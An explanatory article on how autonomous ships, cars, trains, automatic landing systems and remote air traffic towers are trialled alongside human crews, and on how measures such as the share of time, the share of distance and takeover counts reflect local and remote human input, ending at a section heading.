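# How autonomous vehicles and ships earn trust by running alongside human crews, and how local and remote human input is measured

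## What does it mean to run an autonomous system alongside a human crew?

A converted 59-metre US Navy test ship left Mobile, Alabama, on 18 September 2020 and reached Port Hueneme, California, by way of the Panama Canal on 5 November, according to USNI News' *Pentagon ‘Ghost Fleet’ Ship Makes Record-Breaking Trip from Mobile to California* (2020). The ship steered itself about 97 percent of the time. It still carried a crew, and sailors commanded its mission from a remote location, as Lopez (2021) reported in *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz*.

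Before an autonomous ship, car, truck, train or aircraft runs without people, its developer usually runs it alongside them for months or years. Local operators, such as a ship's crew members, safety drivers and pilots, are on board and can take control. Remote operators are qualified people who control, supervise or advise the system from a remote operations centre, which may be hundreds of miles away. The developer logs how much each group did, and developers and regulators use the log to decide whether the system can go further or go with fewer people.

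### Autonomous operation, remote operation and override

Writers use the word "autonomous" in many ways. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018) cites a survey that covered 14 schemes for classifying autonomy. In 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted more settled definitions in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The Code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, so it doesn't apply to Navy vessels, but its definitions work for ships of any kind and mostly for cars too.

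The IMO calls a process or a piece of equipment autonomous if engineers have designed and verified it to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. A control action can be gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting. The term applies to individual processes or equipment, so one ship can have autonomous collision avoidance and an ordinary engine room with engineers in it. The specified conditions are the system's operating limits: the places, weather, traffic and other circumstances in which it has approval to run. A ship that can no longer stay within its limits has to enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. Rødseth mentions dropping anchor and shutting down the propulsion as last resorts.

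Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, use an ordinary autopilot to show that autonomy depends on operating conditions. On open water, with no chance of a collision for a good while, the autopilot is autonomous because nobody needs to watch it. Among obstacles, the same autopilot is merely automatic because a person has to keep judging whether it is still safe. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts someone early enough, it is autonomous again. They conclude that autonomy has no levels, because a process is either autonomous or not under given conditions.

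Remote operation means that people operate functions or systems from outside the ship, and it requires no autonomy. In remote driving, a remote operator directly steers, brakes or sets the speed, whereas in remote assistance the operator answers a question or suggests a path and the system keeps steering. Counts of human help must separate the two, because a system that gets an answer from shore is still driving.

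IMO defines overriding as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. A captain can therefore override a person ashore as well as software by taking back the helm. "Takeover" is a narrower term for any moment when a human assumes control from the system, which California's reports on road testing call a disengagement. IMO wants the means of override to be simple, immediate, and independent of the system being overridden, so that a fault in one does not disable the other.

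### Four arrangements

Rødseth's 2018 paper also contains a handy shorthand for who is where. L stands for local and R for remote. Each gets a number: 0 for nobody, 1 for someone who has to be called, 2 for someone at the controls who is not using them, 3 for someone actively in control. A star marks whoever is in charge. Fitted to the four arrangements that matter here, it gives this:

| Arrangement | Who acts | Who can intervene | Rødseth's shorthand |
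|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A human on board; the system only computes | Nobody needs to, since the system's output moves nothing | L3\*R0 |
| Crewed trial | The system | Local operators at the controls | L2\*R0 |
| Remote control with a crew standing by | A remote operator | The remote operator and the crew | L2R3\* or L1R3\* |
| Nobody aboard | The system | Remote operators only | L0R2\* or L0R1\* |

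In shadow mode, the system computes what it would do while a human is in control, and engineers compare the two. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a mode for this. Engineers electronically disconnect the software from the steering, brakes and accelerator, but leave the sensors and computers on so that the software runs as a "ghost". Nothing it computes can hurt anyone, so it can build up a lot of exposure (hours, distance or number of operations) before it controls anything. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) contrasts this with the older, expensive cycle of collecting data, training offline, testing on the road and starting again whenever a problem turns up. In shadow mode, the human driver's decisions become the training data.

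Shadow mode reveals disagreements between the system and the human, but these are hard to interpret because the human may have been wrong. If the system would have braked where the human did not, the log cannot show whether the car behind would have stopped in time, because that car never had to react. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) addresses this gap with a virtual automated vehicle that runs in the background while the physical one drives, under manual or automated control. A Darmstadt doctoral thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), explains the motive for such methods, which is that critics doubt the credibility of road testing and simulation, despite enormous effort on both. A virtual vehicle only partly solves the problem, because once it takes a different path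 from the real one, someone has to model how the other traffic would have responded.

A crewed trial removes that problem, because the system is in control and real traffic reacts to what it does. In *EDGAR*'s mode for public roads, for example, the software steers, accelerates and brakes within caps on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and the safety driver can override all of it by hand.

But the trial alone can't show whether a takeover was necessary, because each takeover cuts short the event it was meant to prevent. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform that joins a real test car to a simulation, gives an example. A car under software control was making an unprotected left turn at a T-junction. As it and an oncoming car approached the same point, the safety operator took over, slowed down and let the other car pass at 19 km/h. From the moment of takeover, the platform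 continued the drive in simulation using the car's own driving algorithm. The simulated car went first, braking more gently than the human had, and the oncoming car slowed to yield. *VP-AutoTest* treats this as an inappropriate human takeover. That may be right, but the judgment depends on a simulated driver giving way, and the safety operator couldn't be sure the real one would. A count of takeovers therefore includes both necessary and unnecessary ones, and simulation can separate them only as well as it can predict what other people will do.

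A crewed trial can also hide who did the jobs other than steering. Rødseth and Wennersberg list many of these, including energy production, stability and ballasting, and detecting fire and incoming water. A percentage for self-steering doesn't show whether the crew or the system did them.

When a ship is controlled remotely with a crew standing by, the trial tests the data link, the screens and the people ashore, while somebody on board can still take the helm. Two people steering at once would be worse than either alone, so IMO rules out control from more than one location at a time and wants the current control location clearly indicated both on the ship and in the remote operations centre. It also wants the master on board whenever anyone is on board, so the person responsible for the ship is physically there even when a remote operator is steering. This arrangement can show whether a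 person ashore sees enough, soon enough, to handle the ship. It shows little about the software's judgement if the remote operator is steering, and it somewhat overstates how well the operator would manage without a crew, since he or she can ask the bridge about an unexplained noise. The Navy's voyage fell somewhere between this and a crewed trial, because the ship steered itself with a crew on hand and mission command elsewhere.

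Once nobody is aboard, people can help only over the communications link, and if the link fails, the ship must operate without help until it reaches its fallback state. The small repairs and corrections that the crew had been making without anyone logging them become apparent only at this stage. Any mistake now continues unless someone catches it remotely.

A ship with no crew aboard can still depend on human input. IMO requires a human master to be responsible in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene. Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that ships will ever operate entirely without people, partly because owners will not leave such expensive property unsupervised. They also argue that if a remote centre exists anyway, having its staff handle awkward situations is usually cheaper than automating all of them. The record of an uncrewed ship could therefore include a great deal of help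 from people on shore.

The same two authors argue that, for the question of whether a system counts as autonomous, it makes no difference where the operator is. Location only changes how long the operator needs. They write T_MR for the maximum response time, the longest an operator may take to understand the situation and safely assume control, and T_DL for the minimum deadline, the time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need help. Autonomy is safe only while

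T_DL > T_MR.

If the automation can predict ten minutes ahead and the operator needs one minute to take over, the operator is free to do something else. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a remote centre would very likely need less than a minute, and that a crew on or near the bridge would need about the same. They suggest 20 minutes for a crew asleep at night with nobody ashore as backup. On these figures, someone awake on land can take control sooner than someone asleep on board. The figures are their own judgement, drawn from work on control rooms and on cars, where one set of experiments suggested seven seconds. They cover only the time needed to take control, and physical distance still matters for problems such as a fire in the engine room.

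### Why the order is not fixed

A ship can move back and forth among the four arrangements within a single voyage, because some waters are harder to navigate than others. IMO allows the mode of operation (who or what performs each function at a given time, and from where) to change between phases of a voyage, as long as the ship's operating plan describes the procedure and the criteria for the change. Rødseth writes that a ship may be virtually fully autonomous in calm weather on the deep sea, while narrow waters and heavy traffic may call for direct remote control. The U.S. Navy reports that both of its long-distance test ships, *Ranger* in 2020 and *Nomad* after it, went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. A figure such as 97 percent therefore averages over very different waters, including one of the narrowest stretches, where people operated the ship.

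Cars are just as flexible. Besides the two modes already described, *EDGAR* can run as an ordinary production car with the extra hardware switched off. It also has a mode for closed test areas, in which the software does not limit acceleration and the car can reach 130 km/h.

A developer may also put a person back on board. IMO expects that a ship under test may run in modes that differ from its final design, as an added layer of protection, so a ship that will one day sail without a crew can start out with one. After a major software change, or on a new route, the old record comes from a somewhat different operation, and a few weeks with a local operator may be the cheapest way to find out how different. A change ashore can matter too. IMO gives the example of a remote centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second.

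Lopez gives another reason for having people aboard, which has little to do with testing. Ships that can sail with or without a crew help sailors become familiar with autonomous operation more easily than a fully autonomous ship would. This benefit to sailors is separate from how well the ship does its job, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See, of the University of Iowa, distinguished trust, reliance and trustworthiness in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust an autopilot but leave it off because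 there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on what the system can actually do.

On this account, a takeover is primarily evidence of reliance, because it shows what an operator did. Inferring what the operator believed requires a further argument, and inferring how much trust the system deserved requires another.

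Over-reliance comes from trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance comes from too little trust in a capable system. Their example is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In a crewed trial, over-reliance might be a safety driver who fails to intervene when the car is heading into danger, or a company that removes the crew too soon. The left turn in *VP-AutoTest* may have been under-reliance. A safety operator in doubt has good reason to take over, because a needless takeover usually wastes only a few seconds.

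Trust is well calibrated when it matches capability. Kraus et al. (2019) apply this idea to automated driving in *The more you know*, and note that research on how people arrive at calibrated trust is rather scarce. Lee and See add two refinements that matter when reading a trial record. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability change it only slightly. It has low specificity if a person trusts or distrusts the whole system instead of judging each function and moment separately. For example, someone who hears "97 percent autonomous" and trusts the ship equally in mid-ocean and in a canal has trust with low specificity.

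People who readily trust automation are not always worse at noticing its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though this still needs to be investigated.

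They say trust should be based on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. Trust based on several of these can be quite robust, while trust based on only one tends to be fragile. A log of 4,700 nautical miles gives a regulator plenty of information about performance but very little about process or purpose.

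## Where did the practice come from?

In the 1960s, British airlines wanted an autopilot that could land an airliner in fog. Testing it in fog first would have been dangerous, because a pilot who can't see the runway can't easily correct a bad landing. So the airlines first used the system on clear days, with passengers aboard and pilots watching it, and the authorities lowered the permitted visibility in steps. Swedish air traffic controllers and an Australian mining railway later ran similar formal trials, though they were testing quite different things.

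### Automatic landing

The Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), a British government research group dating from the end of the Second World War, first demonstrated its automatic landing system in 1950. In December 1962, the Minister of Aviation told Parliament that the system had made more than 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). The Royal Air Force was bringing it into use in its V bombers. The minister was also discussing a civil version for two new airliners, the Trident for British European Airways and the VC10 for the long-haul airline BOAC.

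The Air Registration Board, which judged whether British airliners were safe to fly, wanted the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. Nobody could check that by counting accidents, since even 10,000 landings is only a thousandth of ten million. Lord Braye, who was pressing the government for progress in the House of Lords, had a much looser standard. He thought the equipment "must be at least 97 per cent. fool-proof" before it went on a passenger aircraft, according to Hansard (1965).

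Much of the case therefore had to come from the design. The Trident had three separate autopilot channels, so the system could detect and drop a faulty one. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* describes a different solution with two autopilots, each with its own monitoring. If the monitoring found a discrepancy, the autopilot in control disengaged and the other took over. Suppose each autopilot fails in one landing out of 3,200, and the failures are independent. Both would then fail in the same landing about once in ten million landings (3,200 × 3,200), and a test programme can realistically check a rate of one in 3,200.

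This works only if the two autopilots are independent. Elliott Brothers, which built them for the VC10, isolated them so that one fault would not affect both. But Lumsden writes that when the first autopilot disconnected, the second was very often slightly out of step with it, and the jolt of the changeover made the second disconnect too. No feasible number of landings could establish the one-in-ten-million figure, but flying the system could show where the assumptions behind it were wrong.

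The developers also automated the landing in stages. Just before touchdown a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. Elliott Brothers planned to automate the flare first and leave the pilot to keep the aircraft lined up with the runway, partly to learn about the problems and partly to win pilots' confidence. The Trident's automation also began with the flare. According to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a column in an engineering journal, the Air Registration Board approved the Trident's automatic flare on 3 June 1965, and a week later 80 passengers flying into Heathrow became the first to experience one on a scheduled flight. 50SKYSHADES's *Why there was more to the HS Trident* describes the same flight as the first automated landing on a commercial service and gives the number of passengers as only 10. The 1965 column was written closer to the event and describes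 more exactly what the autopilot did.

Lord Beswick, speaking for the government in the 1965 debate, said that the next step was to make automatic landing available to airlines by 1967 for passenger flights in good visibility and down to the weather limits already in force. He wanted this partly to familiarise pilots and operators with the system and partly to establish "the complete confidence of the pilots". Four years later BLEU's head, O. B. St. John, said in an address reported in *The necessity for all weather operations* that Tridents and VC10s were landing automatically in good visibility on scheduled services to build up experience. He added that airlines still had to satisfy the board before they could use the system in the weather for which it was meant. Passengers knew about the automatic landings, and Beswick told the Lords that they received a free tie (Hansard, 1969).

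Landings in clear weather were useful evidence about how the autopilot would perform in fog, because it followed radio beams from the Instrument Landing System on the ground and didn't rely on sight. Fog blocked the pilot's view, and with it much of the chance to notice a bad approach and take over. For a car that steers by camera, a good record on clear days is weaker evidence about fog, because fog degrades what the system itself can sense.

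Permitted weather was divided into categories. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) explains that under Category II, the captain had to see the runway from a height of at least 100 feet to monitor the last part of the landing. The manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, obtained that clearance by showing the board a large number of landings on its own test Tridents. For Category III, where the pilot sees the runway very late or hardly at all, the evidence also included flight-recorder data from BEA's Tridents. In February 1969 Beswick gave dates for each step, and a detailed post in the pilots' forum thread *The first autoland in commercial service?* gives the dates when BEA reached them. A forum is a weak source, but its dates fit the others.

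| Permitted conditions | Forecast in February 1969 | Reached by BEA's Tridents |
|---|---|---|
| Category II: runway in sight from at least 100 ft | 1969 | Winter 1970–71 |
| Category IIIA: 200 m visibility along the runway, final decision at 12 ft | 1969 | 1972 |
| Category IIIB: only enough visibility to taxi | 1971 or 1972 | 1975 |

Airports also needed better radio beams, so these delays don't show how much people distrusted the autopilot. BOAC expected the beams to delay its own Category IIIA approval more than the aircraft or crews would. The Trident had its Category II certificate in 1968, according to *Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology*, two winters before BEA had full Category II operations. France followed a different sequence. According to the same forum post, French authorities at first stopped the automation 50 feet above the runway threshold on passenger flights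 and allowed automatic flares only in training. But a French Caravelle landed automatically with passengers in real Category IIIA fog in January 1969, three years before BEA had permission to.

Counting landings also requires a rule for which ones succeeded. *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (AACK), contains a modern one. An automatic landing may count as successful if no relevant system fails, the flare works, and the wheels touch down between 60 and 900 metres past the start of the runway and within a set distance of its centre. The approach has separate tests for speed and for deviation from the correct path.

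BOAC met this problem in its trials. The first phase produced more than 150 automatic touchdowns, and the programme was going well until the third aircraft turned out to flare for too long and land softly, well down the runway. Small aerodynamic differences between aircraft of the same type were enough to keep the first two aircraft's results from carrying over to the third, and the engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate them.

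At a height of 150 feet, the errors of the VC10's automatic landing system were inches rather than feet. But the system kept disconnecting when nothing serious was wrong, and these nuisance disconnects never became rare enough for Category III. BOAC had asked pilots to use the system in good weather to build their confidence, but some of them saw it behave erratically. British Airways, BOAC's successor, abandoned it in 1973. Lumsden names low use as one of the main reasons, since BOAC flew largely to places with little fog. He adds that it took too long to find out whether each repair had worked. The VC10 made about 3,500 automatic landings in service, while the Trident had made more than 50,000 by 1980, so the VC10's engineers probably learned more slowly as well.

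Regulators gave only narrow permission. The Board of Trade, the government department with the final say on the VC10, gave approval through an amendment to the flight operations manual that covered suitably equipped aircraft with suitably trained pilots. *AC 20-191*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, similarly tailors its landing criteria to two kinds of ground guidance, so a good record with one kind of beam does not automatically count for another.

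### Remote control towers

A remote tower replaces the view from an airport's control tower with cameras and screens, so the air traffic controller can work elsewhere. The controller still makes every decision, so testing has to establish whether someone looking at a screen a hundred kilometres away can do the job as well as someone looking out of the window.

SESAR, a European programme to modernise air traffic management, developed the remote tower concept in stages. SESAR's *Final Project Report* lists simulation and two kinds of shadow mode among its methods. In passive shadow mode, the remote controllers watch live traffic and follow the real tower's instructions. According to SESAR's *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, the new system plays no active part. In advanced shadow mode, the remote controller handles the traffic while the local tower stands by to take it back. Live operation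 is the last stage. Shadow mode here compares human controllers with other human controllers, unlike shadow mode in a car.

Passive shadowing can show whether the remote controllers see what they need to and would have given much the same instructions. The advanced stage better shows how they cope under pressure, because in passive shadowing no pilot acts on what they say and someone else is responsible.

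In one three-week trial, twelve Swedish controllers in Malmö shadowed all the day-to-day air and ground traffic at Ängelholm airport, 100 km away, in daylight, dawn, darkness and low visibility. The first feedback that the SESAR Joint Undertaking published was that the controllers found the picture "pretty impressive". The Dutch regulator also took part and listed things to improve.

Sweden's air navigation service, LFV, had set up the Malmö centre in 2006. It continued development there until 2012, then moved the work to Sundsvall and the airport at Örnsköldsvik, over 150 km apart, according to LFV Aviation Consulting (2015). The Swedish regulator gave its approval in October 2014, and round-the-clock service began on 21 April 2015. The period of about eight years from the first centre to approval was one of development, not continuous shadowing. The only shadowing run with a clear length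 lasted three weeks.

The evidence for approving remote towers was quite different from a count of landings. LFV's *Remote Tower Services* mentions more than 250 documents sent to the regulator, covering validation, safety, human factors and system descriptions. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that safety held up in normal and degraded conditions, and that the controllers welcomed the new visual tools. Both organisations were promoting remote towers, and controllers' opinions of a screen are less objective evidence than a touchdown point measured in metres. But humans made every decision at both ends, so there were no autopilot failures to count. Five more Swedish airports have since added remote services, according to Air Traffic Management.

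### AutoHaul

Rio Tinto carries iron ore from 16 mines to four port terminals in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, on more than 1,700 km of its own track. The aim of its AutoHaul project was to run the trains without drivers. In early 2017, trains began running autonomously with a driver on board to monitor them, in a crewed trial on the scale of a whole railway.

By its own count, the company ran 20 percent of all train kilometres this way in July 2017, 50 percent in October and more than 60 percent early in 2018, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto steps closer to fully autonomous trains*. By the end of March 2018 the share was about 65 percent and the total distance had passed 3 million km, according to the company statement in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Rio Tinto Plc Granted accreditation for AutoHaul® project by rail regulator*. The whole network runs more than 8 million km a year,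 so that is roughly four and a half months of its normal traffic.

The two figures show that Rio Tinto was using the system more and how far trains had run in autonomous mode, but neither includes how often a driver stepped in. A train that ran 800 km in autonomous mode with one emergency intervention would add almost as much to the total as one that ran the same distance with none. The rising share may also reflect the number of locomotives fitted with the equipment as much as the software's performance.

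In 2017, representatives of Australia's rail safety regulator also helped to supervise a 100 km trip with nobody on board, between Wombat Junction and Paraburdoo, according to Mining Technology's *Rio Tinto completes trial run of autonomous rail programme*. This was still the only fully driverless run that Rio Tinto had reported when the regulator approved autonomous operation in May 2018, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. On those figures, the company had by then covered about 30,000 times as much distance with drivers aboard as without them.

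Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* quotes a project member who called getting the regulator "across the line" one of the project's biggest challenges, because there were so many hazards to deal with. A driver who watches the track does several jobs besides controlling speed, and Rio Tinto had to find another way to do them or show that they no longer mattered. The company put cameras on its locomotives and at every public level crossing on the network. It also had to persuade its own staff, some of whom doubted that driverless trains would ever work and changed their minds only gradually.

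The permission led to a staged rollout. Engineering News' *Rio Tinto autonomous train makes first delivery 280 km away* reports that a train made the first driverless delivery of ore in July 2018, to a port 280 km away. Rio Tinto planned to finish the programme by the end of that year.

### Does autonomy remove human work or move it?

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that autonomy changes what people do and where they do it more than it removes them. He has worked on undersea robots and autonomous aircraft, and found that even very capable vehicles kept returning to people for information, energy and guidance. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book uses these projects to show that people will continue to have a critical role. MIT News lists him among the scholars who think self-driving technology could deliver its promised benefits without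 full autonomy.

Automatic landing supports his main point, though little of the work moved elsewhere. People had no less to do when the autopilot could first land by itself. The pilots stayed in the cockpit and supervised the last part of the approach instead of flying it. There was also new work outside the cockpit, as BOAC trained its crews in the new procedures, engineers investigated autopilot disconnects, and airports improved their guidance beams. Beswick pointed out in 1965 that landing in fog was no use unless the aircraft could then find its way to the terminal, so taxiways would need guidance as well.

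Remote towers best fit the word "relocation", since the controller moved to another building and kept the job. But the job sometimes grew. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Remote tower for two low-density airports* describes a Norwegian trial in which one person at Bodø provided flight information to Røst airport and Værøy heliport at the same time. Both were very quiet, so traffic at one could safely wait while the operator dealt with the other. The SESAR Joint Undertaking also advertises lower overall staffing costs as a benefit of remote towers, which would be hard to explain if all the work had merely moved.

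AutoHaul fits Mindell's argument about relocation less well. The work of watching the trains has moved to Perth, where staff use on-board cameras, but Mining Technology reports that they can inspect several trains at once. Nobody has to take drivers to and from mid-journey changeovers any more, which Rio Tinto says used to require almost 1.5 million km of road travel a year.

A critic could therefore reply that moving work elsewhere is often a step toward eliminating it. A driver can be on only one train, but once that person works at a desk in Perth, the employer can ask whether he or she could watch three. As the software improves, higher numbers become more plausible. On this view, Mindell mistakes an early stage for a permanent one. He can fairly answer that someone still has to be there when the software can't handle a situation, and that a person responsible for several trains matters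 more than a driver responsible for one.

Both claims can be right because they concern different quantities. Mindell's is strongest as a claim about dependence, since all three systems still need people and would be unsafe or useless without them. It is weaker as a claim about the amount of human work, and the Norwegian towers and AutoHaul are both evidence against it. Settling the matter would require the hours of human work behind each flight or train before and after the change, including work done by people elsewhere, and neither case provides them.

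## How is human input measured, and what separates local from remote?

Measuring the human work behind an autonomous vehicle requires recording where the person was and what they did for each piece of work. Someone can steer a ship from its bridge or from an office, and someone in that office may be steering the ship or only answering a question every few hours. A single percentage usually combines location and task, so readers can't separate them.

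What people do falls roughly into five kinds of work, and they can do almost all of it in either place.

| | Aboard | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Steers | The master takes the helm in harbour | A remote operator steers from a centre |
| Approves | A watchkeeper accepts a course change that the system proposes | A remote operator accepts a plan for passing a blocked lane |
| Advises | A crew member enters the position of a buoy that has moved | A remote operator marks a road as closed |
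| Watches | A safety driver follows the road | A remote operator follows positions and alarms |
| Repairs | An engineer replaces a pump | Restarting a computer, at most |

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked developers of self-driving vehicles what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, replied that its remote operators only give information or advice, such as about an unusual road closure, and that its trucks cannot accept remote steering. At May Mobility, which carries passengers in driverless vehicles, remote operators can suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle proposes, even if it goes beyond the behaviour the company approved in advance. When a Motional robotaxi meets odd traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a proposed plan to its remote centre. An operator there approves the plan or suggests another,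 such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.

A count of "remote sessions" combines approvals, which only give the system permission, with advice, which gives it a new idea. All three companies say that the vehicle's software checks the remote operator's input and acts on it only if it can do so safely.

Repair differs from the other kinds of work because somebody has to be there in person. Motional's remote operators can get a car out of many awkward situations, but the company may send staff to the car when remote help fails.

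### What a ship's papers and logs should contain

Under paragraph 8.6.2 of IMO's voluntary Code for autonomous ships, the description of a mode of operation should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agents (people or software) perform and supervise them, and whether those agents are on board or remote. It should also cover any other staff who take part in a control action, such as a lookout who passes information to the person steering. A summary of how the tasks are divided accompanies the ship's safety certificate.

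That description is a plan, so the record of what people actually did has to come from the log. Paragraph 9.10 calls for the log to have enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. The ship's operator should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state or accident investigators on request. If the plan assigns a job to software but the log shows a crew member doing it every night, either the plan or the software is wrong.

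The 30-day minimum for keeping records is probably long enough for investigating an accident, but it is short for tracking human input over time. The Navy's voyage from Alabama to California took 48 days, so a ship that kept only the minimum would have erased the first 18 days of records before it arrived. IMO wants annual surveys to include operational records where appropriate, but a surveyor might find only the last month's. A regulator who wants to see a year's pattern of human input needs to ask for longer storage in advance and choose a way to add up the entries, because paragraph 9.10 doesn't provide one.

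### A 100-hour voyage

A hypothetical voyage shows how much that choice matters. A cargo ship sails for 100 hours. Its crew steers at 5 knots for 4 hours in harbour, 2 on departure and 2 on arrival. Outside the harbour, the ship travels at a constant 12 knots. The system steers for 90 hours without advice, and during 2 of those hours an engineer on board repairs a fault in the engine room. A remote operator steers for 3 hours in heavy traffic. For another 3 hours, the system steers along a route that a remote operator suggested.

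| Hours | Who steers | Human input | Where the human is | Nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | System | None | – | 1,056 |
| 2 | System | Engine repair | Aboard | 24 |
| 3 | System | Advice | Remote | 36 |
| 3 | Remote operator | Steering | Remote | 36 |
| 4 | Crew | Steering | Aboard | 20 |
| **100** | | | | **1,172** |

The system steers for 93 of the 100 hours and covers 1,116 of the 1,172 nautical miles in that time, or about 95 percent of the distance. No human input is needed in 88 of the hours. Six of the other 12 hours need someone aboard (4 for steering and 2 for the repair), and the remaining 6 need someone ashore. The shipping company could truthfully publish 95, 93 or 88 percent, depending on whether it measures distance under system steering, time under system steering or time without human input.

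Even the 88-hour figure depends on two conventions. The first is how long advice counts as human input. The remote operator may have needed only ten minutes to suggest the route, and if only those ten minutes count, the figure rises to nearly 91 hours. The second is that watching doesn't count as input. Somebody is watching throughout a crewed trial, so if watching counted, no hours would be free of human input.

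### Five measures and what they leave out

Five measures are in common use or easy to calculate from the log. In the formulas, *T* is the vehicle's operating time, *D* is the distance it travels, and the subscript "sys" marks the part of either that is under the system's control. *N* is the number of takeovers, *H* the hours people worked, *V* the number of vehicles and *O* the number of operators on duty.

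| Measure | Formula | The invented voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time | T_sys / T | 93% |
| Share of distance | D_sys / D | 95.2% |
| Takeovers per distance | N / D_sys | 1.8 per 1,000 nautical miles |
| Operator-hours per vehicle-hour | H / T | 0.09 or 2, depending on who counts |
| Vehicles per operator | V / O | 1 |

**Share of time** gives every hour the same weight, so adding easy hours raises it. If the system had steered the ship for another 100 hours on open sea, its share would have risen from 93 to 96.5 percent with no improvement in the software. The measure also covers only steering, so the engine repair does not affect it.

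**Share of distance** gives more weight to fast stretches. People tend to steer in harbours and other tight places, where ships go slowly, so the measure usually makes the system look better. If the crew had steered through the harbour at 2.5 knots instead of 5 for the same 4 hours, they would have done the same amount of work, but the system's share would have risen to 96 percent. Rio Tinto published a share of distance for its trains and the Navy published a share of time for its ship, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

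**Takeovers per distance** counts events and ignores how long they last. If the remote operator steered for 3 hours in one stretch, the voyage has two takeovers, the operator's and the crew's on arrival, or 1.8 per 1,000 nautical miles. If the same 3 hours came in six half-hour stretches, it has seven, or 6.3 per 1,000 nautical miles. The measure also treats a planned takeover at the harbour entrance like an emergency. Axios' *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018) called the count a poor indicator of performance without details of the context. Two years later, Aurora's *Defining progress in 2020* said that both autonomous miles and disengagement rates were rapidly losing their standing as measures of progress.

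**Operator-hours per vehicle-hour** comes closest to measuring the amount of human work, which is the quantity that matters in the argument over Mindell's claim. But the result depends heavily on which hours are counted. Active work on the voyage consisted of 4 hours of steering aboard, 2 of repair, 3 of remote steering and ten minutes of advice, or 0.09 operator-hours per ship-hour. If one watchkeeper was on duty aboard and one remote operator ashore for the whole voyage, counting all their duty hours gives 2, more than twenty times as high. An ordinary ship with one watchkeeper would score 1, so by this second count the trial used twice the labour of an ordinary voyage, even though the system did 93 percent of the steering.

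Developers' logs may support either count. Aurora starts recording a session when the remote operator opens the assistance software, and links the recording to that person. Motional measures how long its operators take to connect and to resolve a request. The wait for an operator to connect may keep the car stopped, even though it isn't human work.

**Vehicles per operator** is the figure that matters most for staffing costs. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote operators are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per operator, including any that are parked. This average doesn't show what happens when several vehicles need help at once.

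Suppose one remote operator is responsible for ten ships like the invented one, and each needs remote steering for 3 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average the operator is steering for less than a third of the shift. The chance that two or more ships need steering at the same moment is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ − 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.035.

So for about three and a half hours in every 100, at least one ship that needs steering has nobody to steer it. Fog or a closed port would make this worse by affecting several ships at once. Steering through traffic can't wait in a queue the way a request for advice can when the vehicle is able to stop safely. IMO wants a remote centre that operates several ships to hold a separate minimum manning document for each ship and an approved master plan for keeping watch over all of them.

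### Which number lets the crew leave

Whether the crew can be removed depends on the 6 hours that needed someone aboard, which none of the five measures includes. If the crew had done the 3 hours of steering that the remote operator did, the hours that needed someone aboard would have risen from 6 to 9. The system would still have steered for 93 percent of the time and 95 percent of the distance, with the same number of takeovers. If the engine had not broken down, the hours that needed someone aboard would have fallen from 6 to 4, and the system's shares would again have stayed the same.

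Before the ship can sail without a crew, those 6 hours have to fall to zero or be covered in another way. The 4 hours in harbour are easier to cover because the company knows when they will come. A remote operator could take over the steering, or a few people could board at the harbour entrance. The 2-hour repair is harder because it can come without warning a thousand miles from land. The owner would need spare machinery to keep the ship running despite the fault, or a fallback state in which the ship can wait safely until engineers arrive.

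Six hours is also a minimum, because it leaves out any small repairs that nobody logged.

The 6 hours of remote input are useful for a different decision, which is how many people the company needs ashore and how good the data link has to be. Adding them to the 6 hours aboard would give a total of 12, which helps with neither decision.

### Aurora's indicator

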